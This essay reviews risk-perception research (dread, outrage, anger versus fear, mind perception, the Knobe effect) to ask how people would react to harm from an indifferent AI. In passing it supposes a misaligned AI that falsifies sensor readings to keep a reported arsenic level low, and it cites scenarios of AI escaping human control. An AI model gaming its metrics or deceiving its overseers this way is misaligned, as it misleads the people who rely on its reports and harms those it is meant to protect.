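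The weak point in this argument is the scale for gut-level dread. On the other scales people rate the hazard, but on this one they rate how they feel about it, and they may well feel worse about a hazard because someone is behind it. Malice could then raise a dread score even if nobody was asked about malice. The scale also matters a great deal. Among 95 lay people in Slovic and colleagues' data, average perceived risk across the 30 hazards correlated 0.68 with gut-level dread and 0.71 with fatal consequences, but only −0.05 with voluntariness and −0.07 with controllability. Telling people that an AI would be uncontrollable may therefore do little to make it seem riskier unless they also come to dread it.

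In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, unfamiliarity lowered the perceived risk of a hazard about as much as dread raised it. People may find it hard to fear something they know little about, which could be a problem for anyone describing a kind of AI system that does not exist yet.

Unfamiliarity seems to matter more once something goes wrong. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed no one immediately, but it led to stricter regulation and cost the industry heavily. Slovic and colleagues think people took it as a sign that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. In one of their studies, 78 students rated how much they would see an accident with one or two deaths as a warning of worse to come. The ratings correlated 0.58 with a hazard's dread score, 0.71 with its unfamiliarity and 0.92 with the two combined. By this logic, a minor AI accident that the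 developers could not explain might alarm people more than a deadlier bus crash, even if no malice was involved.

### Where terrorism lands

Slovic's map did not include terrorism. Sargent and Brooks (2010), in *Terrorism in Australia*, added it by surveying 340 people at a shopping centre in Western Australia about terrorism and four of Slovic's hazards. On a five-point scale where lower numbers meant more dread, people feared terrorism most (2.34), followed by pollution from burning coal (2.62). But on the overall dread score, coal ranked as slightly more dreaded than terrorism (2.30 against 2.36). People were also slightly more worried about coal's effects on future generations than about terrorism's, and less satisfied with how the government was controlling coal pollution.

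Coal burning is an indifferent threat, since power companies want electricity and the smoke is a side effect. So the hostile threat ranked first when people were asked about fear, and the indifferent one ranked first on the broader measure. We would expect this if malice affects fear but not the other ratings. The evidence is thin, though, because the survey covered only five hazards and the overall scores barely differed. Sargent and Brooks measured only dread and familiarity, and their familiarity questions were not very reliable.

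For *Psychometric and Demographic Predictors of the Perceived Risk of Terrorist Threats* (2013), Mumpower, Shi and colleagues asked 924 American adults about four attacks, including a poisoned water supply. People rated how severe and how likely each attack was, how many people it would affect and how well they understood it. They did not rate intent, and a rating would have revealed little because all four attacks were deliberate. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg came a little closer to measuring perceived intent by asking 294 people about the terrorists themselves. Respondents thought terrorist organisations were competent enough to carry out their threats, and many thought terrorists were confused or misinformed.

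William Burns wrote in *The Path Well Taken* (Cato Unbound, 2009) that intentionality and malevolence set terrorism apart from other disasters. He and Slovic had earlier given students in the San Diego area 16 scenarios, some intentional and some not, including explosions and the release of anthrax. The results suggested that terrorism preoccupies the public more than other disasters do. The study varied intent between scenarios instead of asking people to rate it.

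A later survey added questions about morality, with 418 household members and 88 students rating 24 societal risks on 23 scales, including how reprehensible each risk was. The moral ratings merged with dread into a single factor, so people tended to dread the same risks that they condemned. But even apart from dread, the moral ratings helped predict how risky something seemed. This is probably the best sign that the standard map leaves something out, and the risk consultant Peter Sandman's list of "outrage factors" has a moral item too. The moral ratings still don't measure malice, because people can condemn the mine's managers as well as the poisoner.

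Malice doesn't guarantee attention, either. People in civil wars kill one another on purpose, yet Regulation's *A False Sense of Insecurity* (2004) argues that terrorists probably killed far fewer people in the previous hundred years than died in any number of civil wars that went unnoticed.

### Rating 71 futures for AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, applied a version of the method to AI. They wrote 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, such as AI driving cars, destroying many jobs or destroying humanity. They then asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to each rate 15 random scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and how positive or negative the development would be. The term "expert" is used loosely, as only 57 of the 119 called themselves experts or recognised authorities.

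On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average risk rating was 34.7 and the experts' was 19.3. The experts also saw more benefit (15.3 against −5.2) and thought the scenarios likelier overall. But they did not rate everything as safer than the public did:

| In ten years, AI... | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | 77.8 | 67.7 | 90.5 |
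| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | 43.9 | 18.1 | −24.2 |
| destroys humanity | 42.3 | 30.7 | −19.8 | −76.0 |
| considers humans as a threat | 39.3 | 23.3 | −11.6 | −46.7 |

Both groups rated misuse by criminals the riskiest of all 71 scenarios. This seems to fit the idea that people fear hostile threats most, but criminal misuse is also familiar, and both groups thought it very likely. The scenario in which AI sees people as a threat got a lower risk rating than the one in which people lose control of AI, although the first sounds more hostile. But that scenario describes an attitude and mentions no harm.

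The public rated the end of humanity 42.3 for personal risk and AI decisions about hiring and firing 58.0, so these ratings can't be a measure of how bad the outcome would be. People may have rated the end of humanity lower because they thought it unlikely, although across all 71 scenarios the public's risk ratings were only weakly correlated with likelihood (0.15, not statistically reliable). They may also have been rating how much a development would intrude on their lives.

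Brauner and colleagues included no scales for dread, control or intent, so their results can't show where AI belongs on Slovic's map. The results show that perceived benefit affected the public's overall judgment of AI about twice as strongly as perceived risk, and the experts' judgment about three times as strongly. Both groups' expectations may have changed considerably since 2024.

### Deaths on the road

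Ratings alone don't show whether dread changes what people do. The best-known evidence on this comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's 2004 paper, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*. He used "dread risks" to mean rare events that kill many people at once, which is narrower than Slovic's factor. He argued that after the attacks of September 2001 many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. Comparing the last three months of 2001 with earlier years, he estimated that 353 additional people died on the road, more than the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. He later estimated about 1,500 additional deaths over twelve months.

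In *Driving Fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) accounted for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and estimated that the attacks led to 327 additional driving deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps as many as 2,300 in all. Su and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, questioned whether increased driving explained the deaths. They found that the rise in fatal crashes was in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose, and suggested that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* that deaths had risen more in states where driving had increased more, and that driving had increased most near New York and where roads and cars made it easy.

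Spain did not follow the American pattern. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that after the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, people took fewer trains but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Dread may have put people in Spain off trains without leading them to drive instead. In the United States, longer airport queues, as well as dread, may have put people off flying.

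The road deaths are fairly good evidence that a frightening event can change behaviour in harmful ways. But we can't use them to separate the effect of dread from the effect of malice, because the attacks were both catastrophic and deliberate. To do that, researchers would need to study an accident that killed as many people just as suddenly and got as much coverage.

### The trouble with averages

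Critics also object that the map describes hazards rather than how any individual thinks. On average, people rate nuclear power high on both dread and risk, and bicycles low on both, so dread and perceived risk rise together across hazards. This doesn't show that the people who dread nuclear power most also rate its risk highest.

Slovic and colleagues tested this on their own data. When they compared 95 people's ratings of one hazard at a time, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged only 0.19, against 0.68 when they compared different hazards. It was 0.24 for nuclear power and 0.07 for bicycles. Sjöberg has similarly complained that the model explains only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk.

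They reply that individual answers are noisy because people make careless mistakes and use the ends of a scale differently. Averaging removes much of this noise. A correlation can also appear only if answers vary. If everyone gives nuclear power a 7 for dread, dread can't explain why some people find it riskier than others do. When Gardner and colleagues surveyed 367 people who were likely to disagree about nuclear power, including Sierra Club members and nuclear engineers, they found many of the same relationships as in the averaged data. Slovic and colleagues still claim only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals, which seems fair.

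The link between how risky people thought a hazard was and how much they wanted that risk reduced held up better when people were compared on the same hazard, with an average correlation of 0.43. So the data give some reason to think that a listener who comes to see AI as riskier will want more done about it, but less reason to think that making the listener dread AI is the way to bring that about.

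## How anger and blame change the reaction

People tend to dread the risks that they also condemn, so some of what looks like fear of a hostile threat may be anger. Peter Sandman put a similar idea into a formula that risk communicators still use. His *Risk Communication* (1987) starts with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Radon almost certainly killed more Americans each year than all the toxic waste sites on the government's Superfund list, yet millions of people who never tested their homes for it were deeply worried about toxic waste.

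### Hazard plus outrage

Sandman called the death rate "hazard" and everything else that alarms people "outrage", and he wrote that risk is the sum of the two. This defines "risk" as he thought the public uses the word. The two can't literally be added, because hazard is measured in deaths per year and outrage has no unit. According to *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model* (Gruetzmacher, 2024), Sandman later explained in a footnote that another form of the equation would be more accurate, and that he chose a plus sign because lay readers would find it easier to understand.

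Gruetzmacher, an industrial hygienist, prefers to multiply hazard by outrage rather than add them. The choice matters most when either is close to zero. Suppose we score both from 0 to 10 and give radon an 8 for hazard and a 0 for outrage, since it occurs naturally and nobody is to blame. Adding gives 8 and predicts that people will be fairly alarmed, while multiplying gives 0 and predicts that they will ignore it, which is closer to what Sandman saw. If multiplying is more accurate, a very large danger that makes nobody angry could attract almost no concern. But these scores are invented, and neither writer offers data that could decide between the two formulas.

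Sandman's "outrage" covers more than anger. It includes how familiar and memorable a danger is, and an unfamiliar danger can make people nervous without making them angry at anyone. Here, "outrage" means only anger and moral objection over how a risk came about and who imposed it.

Sandman's *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (1991) pairs features that make a risk seem safe with features that make it seem risky. Five of the risky features fit AI well: coerced, industrial, controlled by others, unfair, and described by untrustworthy sources. The mine that lets arsenic into the town's water has all five, even though its managers never wanted anyone to fall ill. The townspeople never agreed to the risk and can't control it, and the managers benefit from the ore while other people fall ill. If the managers have hidden their test results, the townspeople will stop trusting them.

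Most of these features need someone to blame, or at least someone in charge. Rain can't be an untrustworthy source, and Sandman's example of a coerced risk is being pushed down a mountain on skis, which requires someone to push. But none of the five requires a person who wants the harm, and malice is not one of the twelve. The closest item is "morally relevant", which Sandman illustrated in 1987 with pollution and child molesters.

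Sandman also thought that communicators could raise concern about a serious hazard by increasing public outrage, and cited two successful campaigns, against drunk driving and second-hand smoke. Drunk drivers and smokers harm others while pursuing something else, so these campaigns are encouraging precedents for explaining an indifferent threat. However, he gave no figures for either campaign, and in both cases the public could be angry with a familiar sort of person.

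Sandman also compared two hazards that have no culprit. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country. Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. The expected number of deaths over the decade is 500 in both cases, but Sandman thought the public would probably accept A and certainly not B. An AI catastrophe would be more like B, so on his account it should arouse strong objections even if nobody intended it.

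### A flood, a dam owner and a saboteur

When people say they blame a drought for killing the grass, they only mean that the drought caused it. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* reserves the word for a hostile attitude towards someone who seems to have done or thought something wrong. Other psychologists treat blame as a less emotional judgement. Both sides agree that people begin by connecting something immoral with a person or group, then consider whether it was intentional, what the reasons were and whether those reasons justify it.

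We can ask four questions about a physical harm: did someone cause it, did they intend it, could they have foreseen it, and could they have prevented it? Suppose a flood destroys the same 200 houses in one of three ways. In the first, a river bursts its banks after record rain. In the second, a dam fails because its owner put off repairing a crack that an inspector had warned him about. In the third, a saboteur blows up the dam to drown the people below.

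| Question | Flood | Dam owner | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone cause it? | No, the rain did | Yes, by leaving the crack | Yes |
| Did they intend it? | No one to ask about | No | Yes |
| Could they have foreseen it? | No one to ask about | Yes, the inspector warned him | Yes, it was the plan |
| Could they have prevented it? | No one to ask about | Yes, by paying for the repair | Yes, by leaving the dam alone |

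At first, the flood gives people nobody to be angry with. They may then ask who allowed houses on the flood plain, and if they find a planner who ignored the maps, the flood starts to resemble the failed dam. Finding someone to blame can make people angry, which seems to encourage them to look for further causes. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff prompted some Americans to feel angry and others to feel sad, then asked them about the causes of the September 11 attacks. The angry group came up with more causes.

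The saboteur's intention is almost enough to decide how much we blame him, and nobody needs to ask whether he could have foreseen the result. Our blame for the dam owner depends almost entirely on whether he could have foreseen the damage, whether he could have prevented it, and what his reasons were. People will be furious if he spent the repair money on a yacht, but many will forgive him if he spent it on another dam in worse condition, even though the water did the same damage. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* gives a smaller example, in which a man who talks over a woman seems disrespectful until we learn that he is deaf in one ear and didn't realise she was speaking.

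The makers of a misaligned AI would probably be in the dam owner's position. They wouldn't have wanted the harm, but because researchers have been warning about it for years, the makers would find it hard to say that nobody could have known. It is less clear whether people would also blame the AI. There is some evidence that people feel less outrage at an algorithm than at a person who does the same thing.

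### Anger that makes a danger look bigger

If blame produces anger, and anger makes a danger look bigger, that would be a simple explanation of the gap. Secher found support for this in his thesis. Violence between people formed a separate class of hazards, which people saw as morally significant and hard to control. They overestimated the risk from these malicious hazards, but underestimated other risks or judged them about right. Malicious hazards also made them angrier.

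Malicious hazards differ from others in at least two ways: they involve an agent who deliberately does harm, and they make people angry. Secher varied the two separately. Participants he made angry saw more risk than a control group did, but changing participants' beliefs about the agent had no effect.

This result suggests that malice makes a danger look bigger because it makes people angry. That fits *No Child Left Alone*, where disapproving of a mother's reasons made people see more danger. The result also suggests that an indifferent threat would look just as big if it made people equally angry, but the evidence for this is weaker. Secher concluded that researchers still need a valid way to manipulate belief in an agent, so his method may not have changed what people believed.

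### Anger that makes a danger look smaller

A better-known line of research found the opposite. *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) started from the theory that each emotion comes with its own view of events. In this theory, frightened people feel uncertain and powerless. Angry people, like happy people, feel certain about what happened and able to do something about it, so they should expect things to turn out well.

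The paper reports four studies. In the first, 75 students chose between two programmes for fighting a disease, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. Students with a fearful temperament tended to avoid the gamble, and those with an angry temperament were more willing to take it. In the second, 601 people rated their chances of experiencing various good and bad events, such as a heart attack before the age of 50, compared with other people like them. Fearful people were pessimistic, while angry people were optimistic and answered more like happy people. In the third, with 118 people, the difference between angry and fearful people was much larger for events that were neither clearly controllable nor clearly beyond control. The fourth study induced fear and anger instead of measuring temperament, and the two emotions again had opposite effects.

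In *Focusing on appraisals*, Lu, Xie and Zhang (2013) found the same contrast, with anger making driving seem less risky and fear making it seem riskier.

After the September 11 attacks, Lerner tested the theory on a real danger. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) used a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the same number of people answering at home through their televisions in November 2001. Participants judged the probability of five terrorism-related events, such as being injured in an attack, and three routine risks, such as being a victim of other violent crime, over the following 12 months. The researchers used news coverage of the attacks to induce fear or anger. In pilot tests,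 some video clips had made people afraid and others had made them angry, according to the researchers' own account, which Schneier reproduced in *Security Perception* (2008).

Fear made people estimate the risk as higher and plan more precautions, and anger did the opposite. The same pattern appeared for the fear and anger people already felt. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

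Almost everyone's estimates were far too high. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Lerner called this an "overwhelming overestimation". So the anger clips probably moved people closer to the truth. We would not expect that if anger were why people exaggerate hostile threats.

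ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that angry people generally rated further attacks as less likely than frightened people did, but supported tougher policies.

### Can both be right?

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two findings is that the studies used different comparison groups. Secher compared angry people with a control group. *Understanding emotion in context* (Wormwood, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes Lerner's national experiment as a comparison between angry people and frightened ones. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that calm people put the chance of an attack at 15%, angry people at 20% and frightened people at 30%. Secher would then find that anger raises perceived risk, Lerner would find that angry people see less risk than frightened people, and both findings would be correct. An experiment that asked all three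 groups about the same danger would test this explanation.

It can't be the whole explanation, because Lerner and Keltner also found that angry people resembled happy ones. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated Lerner and Keltner's first three studies in a single survey of 780 Americans. They had their analysis plan reviewed before collecting any data. As in the original, people with angrier temperaments were more optimistic overall, and people with more fearful ones were less so.

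However, the overall result combined two opposite patterns. For good events, such as a doubled income, angrier people were much more optimistic (a regression coefficient of 0.68). For bad events, such as cancer or a stolen car, they were more pessimistic (−0.20), about as pessimistic as fearful people (−0.22). Secher asked about hazards, which are bad events, so his result fits the replication.

Whether angry people appear optimistic also depends on statistical adjustment, because these coefficients compare people who are equally fearful and equally happy. Without that adjustment, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.15 between anger and optimism overall, and −0.28 for bad events. Angry people are often anxious and unhappy too, so in everyday life angrier people tend to be more pessimistic. But the replication measured temperament and did not try to make anyone angry, so it is not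 direct evidence about the video clips or Secher's angry participants.

The effect of anger may also depend on how recent the attack is. Wormwood and colleagues began testing students in Boston within a day of the 2013 marathon bombing, which happened less than a mile from their campus. Half of the students wrote for four minutes about something that had made them angry, and the rest wrote about their daily routine. They then saw blurred pictures of men for half a second each and decided whether each man was holding a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet. In the first nine days after the bombing, angry students were worse at telling the two apart and more inclined to see a gun. Groups tested one to two months and five months after the bombing showed no such effect. The national experiment took place about two months after September 11, when that kind of anger may already have lost its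 influence. But the Boston groups were small, with 44 to 57 students each, and the researchers dropped 13 people because the writing task had not produced the right mood.

The effect of anger may also depend on what people are angry about. Wormwood and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which angry people thought annoying events, like getting stuck in traffic, were more likely than sad people did. Mandel and Vartanian's *Bush vs. Ben Laden* found that a bad mood made George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden seem more threatening only through people's negative feelings about the man himself. This suggests that anger makes a danger look bigger when people direct it at the source. But the angry viewers in the national experiment were presumably angry with terrorists, and they still gave lower estimates than frightened viewers did.

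The difference in comparison groups therefore seems the best explanation, and the difference between good and bad events helps complete it. Anger probably makes people see a bad event as somewhat more likely than calm people do, and fear has a larger effect. If so, anger can explain part of the extra risk people see in hostile threats, but probably not most of it.

### Angry at the unjust, scared of the powerful

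Few experiments compare a hostile group directly with an indifferent one, but *Angry at the Unjust, Scared of the Powerful* (Giner-Sorolla and Maitner, 2013) reports two. In the first, 60 British students read a page designed to look like BBC News, which described a type of terrorist group. Some read that the groups actively sought to harm Westerners. Others read that the groups' actions had "devastating consequences" for Westerners, although the groups had little interest in harming them. The page also described the groups either as large, rich and well armed or as small and poor.

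Students were angrier with the hostile groups than with the indifferent ones (4.64 against 3.78 out of 7), but hostility had no reliable effect on fear. They were more afraid of the powerful groups than of the weak ones (4.51 against 3.39). They also had a stronger desire to retaliate against the hostile groups and to keep away from them. Power had no reliable effect on anger or on either of these desires.

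The second experiment used a representative sample of 1,072 Americans and came closer to the AI case. The indifferent groups were "driven by their own interests, and don't seem to worry about America", but their violence had very bad consequences for Americans. In two hostile versions, the groups wanted either revenge for past exploitation or the elimination of America. Again, hostility raised anger and power raised fear. Hostility also raised support for sending troops, deporting sympathisers and spending more on security, and lowered support for negotiation. Power raised support for all four. People were about equally angry with the vengeful groups and the hateful ones, so the wish to do harm seems to have mattered more than the reason for it.

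These experiments come closer to measuring the gap than any others described so far. They suggest that hostile threats make people angrier, but not more afraid, and that this anger increases demand for action. Giner-Sorolla and Maitner's statistical tests support this explanation, since anger accounted for part of hostility's effect on the policies people wanted, and fear did not.

The results for each emotion hold the other constant. Anger and fear were closely correlated in the American sample (0.67), so hostile groups may well have frightened people more in total, but the analysis would have attributed the difference to anger. The results therefore show only that hostility adds no fear beyond what usually comes with anger. Students in the British experiment also still rated hostile groups as a greater threat overall (5.08 against 4.07).

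The descriptions weren't perfectly matched either. A group that is trying to hit Americans will presumably hit more of them, as with the coin that Jason threw on purpose. But only the indifferent version explicitly described the groups' actions as very damaging, which should have made those groups look worse.

The American participants partly doubted that the indifferent groups meant no harm. They rated those groups' intent to harm the United States at 4.09 out of 7, slightly above the middle of the scale, compared with more than 5.7 for the hostile groups. People may have the same doubt about an AI described as indifferent. The participants rated the indifferent groups' injustice at 4.87, below the hostile groups' 5.73 and 5.84 but still well above the middle. The indifferent groups were violent, so people had grounds to condemn them whatever the groups felt about America. An AI that falsifies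 sensor readings might seem much less unjust.

If people react to AI as they did to these groups, telling them how powerful an AI could become should make them more afraid and somewhat more willing to support action. They would have less reason to be angry than if they were told about a hostile machine, unless they direct their anger at the company that built the AI.

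## Whether people see a mind behind the harm

Giner-Sorolla and Maitner's participants could be angry with armed groups because those groups consist of people. An AI is a less obvious target for anger. People can think an AI callous only if they believe it knew what it was doing, and malicious only if they believe it can want people to suffer. Psychologists call such judgements, that something can think and act or that it can feel, mind perception.

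### A frog, a baby, a robot and God

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, had people compare 13 characters online, two at a time, including a frog, a spaniel, a five-month-old baby, an accountant, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, so one person might judge whether the baby or the robot was more capable of feeling pain, while another compared their capacity to make plans. The researchers averaged the answers from 2,399 completed surveys and ran a factor analysis, the same method that produced the map of dread.

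They found two factors, which they called Experience and Agency. A loading measures how closely the ratings for one capacity follow a factor, with 1 as the maximum. Hunger (0.97), fear (0.93) and pain (0.89) had the highest loadings on Experience. Self-control (0.97), telling right from wrong (0.93) and memory (0.91) had the highest loadings on Agency, and planning was lower at 0.82.

People place a robot and a baby at opposite corners of this scheme. We may think a robot can form complex goals but is less able to feel pain or fear, while we readily believe that a baby has feelings but not plans (Theriault and Young, 2014).

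A robot that plans but feels little closely resembles the AI that safety researchers worry about. But malice seems to require some capacities from the Experience factor. Rage loaded 0.78 on Experience and 0.58 on Agency, and desire, which the survey defined as longing or hoping for things, loaded 0.76 and 0.64. Someone who thinks a machine can't feel may therefore also doubt that it can want anything, although an AI can pursue a goal without longing for it.

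Kismet is a dated example, since it responded to people with glances, facial expressions and babbling. A chatbot that can hold a conversation might score differently on both factors. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) also argues that the two factors may describe how people tell different beings apart rather than how they divide up mental life itself. This objection matters less here, because the issue is how people tell a machine from a person.

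### Shocks from the next room

A harm can feel different when people see a mind behind it. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) tested 48 people in a laboratory and analysed the results of 43. Each participant had a partner in the next room who was secretly working for the researchers. On the key trials, the partner chose whether the participant would compare musical tones or rate the discomfort of an electric shock.

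In one group, the partner chose the shock. In the other, the partner chose the tones, but the participant got the shock anyway, knowing that the computer was swapping the two tasks without the partner's knowledge. Participants in both groups saw the partner's choice and the coming task on a screen, so the shocks didn't surprise them. The researchers had set the voltage beforehand to a level each person found very uncomfortable.

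On a 7-point scale, people rated the intended shocks at 3.62 and the unintended ones at 3.00. The groups had not differed in practice rounds, when a computer gave the shocks. Ratings of the unintended shocks also fell from one block of trials to the next as people got used to them, but the intended shocks stayed just as unpleasant.

The study was small and the difference was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.03). Still, the result suggests that when victims call an intended harm worse, they may be describing what they feel. Medical Xpress (2012) reports a follow-up by Gray in which good intentions eased the pain of a shock.

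In *Model-based representational similarity analysis of blood-oxygen-level-dependent fMRI captures threat learning*, a brain-imaging study of 26 people, participants expected more shocks from a partner who chose intentionally than from one who did not, so the result concerns threat and not just blame or pain. Afterwards they also remembered getting more shocks from the intentional partner, although this difference only just reached significance.

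None of these studies provides evidence about indifference. In Gray and Wegner's study, the partner gained nothing by choosing the shock over the tones, so participants had good reason to suspect spite.

### The chairman who didn't care

The philosopher Joshua Knobe did test indifference, although he was studying what people mean by "intentionally". For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003), 78 people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman whose vice-president proposes a new programme that will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. A second version of the story replaced "harm" with "help" and changed almost nothing else.

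Like the managers of the mine that pollutes the town's water, the chairman knows about the harm, doesn't want it and gives it no weight. Even so, 82% of readers said he harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the version in which he helped the environment, only 23% said he did so intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, knowing that this will put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire and not caring what happens to them. 77% said he put them there intentionally. When the same order instead took the soldiers out of the line of fire, 30% said he took them out intentionally. Across the two experiments, people gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, and 1.4 for praise when it was good.

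These results don't show how much of the blame was for not caring. The chairman also knew about the harm and went ahead, and people might condemn anyone who did that. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) describes a study by Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle that separated not caring from knowingly going ahead. In one version of their story, the chief executive says that harm to the environment would be unfortunate, but that profits are his main concern. He knows as much as the uncaring executive, has the same priority and makes the same decision. 40% of participants said that he harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 82% for the uncaring executive. So a lack of concern made a large difference by itself, at least to whether people called the harm intentional.

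### Why people call it intentional

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the Knobe effect, and their explanations have different implications for machines.

Knobe suggested that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad, perhaps because they are more willing to blame than to praise. If so, the effect could extend to any agent people are willing to blame.

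Fred Adams and Annie Steadman thought that people said "intentionally" only to express blame. They accepted that people talk this way, as Knobe noted in a later reply, but doubted that it shows what people think an intentional act is. Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, cite a study that supports this view. In that study, people could choose between descriptions, and a large majority preferred to say that the chairman "knowingly" harmed the environment, while only a few chose "intentionally".

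In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested the idea by giving people other ways to express blame. In their first study, 67 people ranked four statements about the chairman. Two said that he knowingly harmed the environment and deserved blame for it, but one added that he did it intentionally and the other that he did not. Either would do if people just wanted to condemn him, but 52% ranked the "intentionally" version first and 21% the version that denied it. The two findings are compatible, because people can think "knowingly" is the better word and still think "intentionally" is true.

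Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, offers an explanation based on trade-offs. A driver who pays a toll to cross a bridge pays it intentionally, although she only wants to get to the other side. On this view, people see damage to the environment as something the chairman accepts in exchange for profits, but they don't see a benefit to the environment that way. This would apply easily to an AI that gives up clean water to keep the reported arsenic level low, provided people believe it knew about the water.

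Other researchers think people are judging the chairman's character. This explanation might not apply as well to software, since it is unclear whether people think it has a character. Skulmowski and colleagues also object that the story is odd, because a real chairman would keep his indifference to himself. The effect is still well established. Sytsma and colleagues list replications with different stories, languages and groups of people.

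Whether people call an act intentional also depends on how the question describes it. Monroe and colleagues had 56 students read about a businessman who gave $10 million to a school for poor children, either freely or because a group had threatened to kill him. Students who read about the threat rated his helping the children as much less intentional than those who read that he gave freely (2.44 out of 7, against 5.68). The threat made less difference to their ratings of concrete acts such as writing the cheque (4.76 against 6.18). People might agree that the AI at the treatment works intentionally falsified the readings, yet hesitate to say that it intentionally poisoned the town.

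### Evil as not caring

If people see indifference as a large part of evil, an accurate description of a misaligned AI might alarm them more than its designers' good intentions reassure them. The science news site Labroots describes five experiments by the psychologist Ori Friedman and colleagues, with 2,231 participants in all. Participants read short stories in which someone makes a request of a good or evil being, human or supernatural, and rated how likely the being was to grant it.

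People can make requests without meaning to. For example, a man might read an inscription aloud without realising that it is a wish for his neighbour's house to burn down. In such cases, participants expected a good being to consider what the person intended, and an evil one to ignore that and carry out the request. They assumed that evil beings are indifferent to whatever doesn't affect their own aims. As Friedman put it, people "don't just think that evil agents focus exclusively on causing harm".

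An AI that keeps the reported arsenic level low by falsifying the readings behaves much like the evil being in these stories, because it follows its instructions literally and ignores what people wanted. But participants in the experiments were asked how an evil being would behave, not whether a being that behaves this way is evil, so their answers don't show that people would consider the AI evil. Friedman's team also suspected that an evil being that wanted to harm someone might pay close attention to that person's intentions to exploit them.

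People may also read more malice into an act than its description contains. In *The 'Worst Motive' Fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain collected 323 responses to stories about someone with one good and one bad reason for a plan. In one story, a politician wants to hire an engineer because he needs work and because he could mislead her opponent's voters. He refuses to mislead anyone, so she can either give him honest work or hire a hacker to mislead the voters. The worse people rated a motive, the more they expected the character to act on it. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the stories stated the bad motive openly. The finding seems more relevant to an AI company, which may want both to help people and to make money, than to an AI that has neither motive.

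People seem to blame known indifference more like malice than like an accident. Knobe's indifferent chairman received an average blame rating of 4.8 out of 6, which leaves little room for a higher one, although Knobe didn't test a chairman who hated the environment. Giner-Sorolla and Maitner did include hostile groups, and people thought them only somewhat more unjust than indifferent ones. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, people rated someone who hurt a person deliberately at 69 for meanness and someone who did it by accident at 26. These scales can't be combined, so the comparison is only suggestive, and the ratings are much weaker evidence about fear.

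### When an algorithm turns women down

All the callous agents so far were people or imaginary beings. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies of how people react when a machine does something they would condemn in a person. Most were about a technology company that hires almost no women because the screener of its applications rates women lower. For some participants the screener was a human resources specialist, and for others it was a self-learning algorithm. The table shows results from three of the studies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

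| What people rated | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The screener's prejudice | 59 | 75 |
| Whether the screener intended not to hire women | 54 | 75 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company before learning of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 65 | 60 (no reliable difference) |
| The company's legal liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

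The first three rows come from a study of 804 Americans. Bigman and colleagues first recruited 240 people, found no significant difference in outrage and then recruited more, which would be a concern if this were the only study. But five replications found the same result. They covered race and age as well as gender, and included a British sample of 1,503 people. Once the researchers took perceived prejudice into account, whether the screener was an algorithm or a person made no difference to outrage. People seem to have been less outraged at the algorithm because they thought it was less prejudiced.

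Readers could easily suppose that the specialist disliked women, while the algorithm might only have picked up a pattern in its data. The study therefore compared a presumably hostile person with a presumably indifferent machine, and outrage differed by 12 points out of 100. To find out whether people excuse machines simply for being machines, researchers would also need to test reactions to a specialist who has nothing against women but downgrades them because of misleading statistics.

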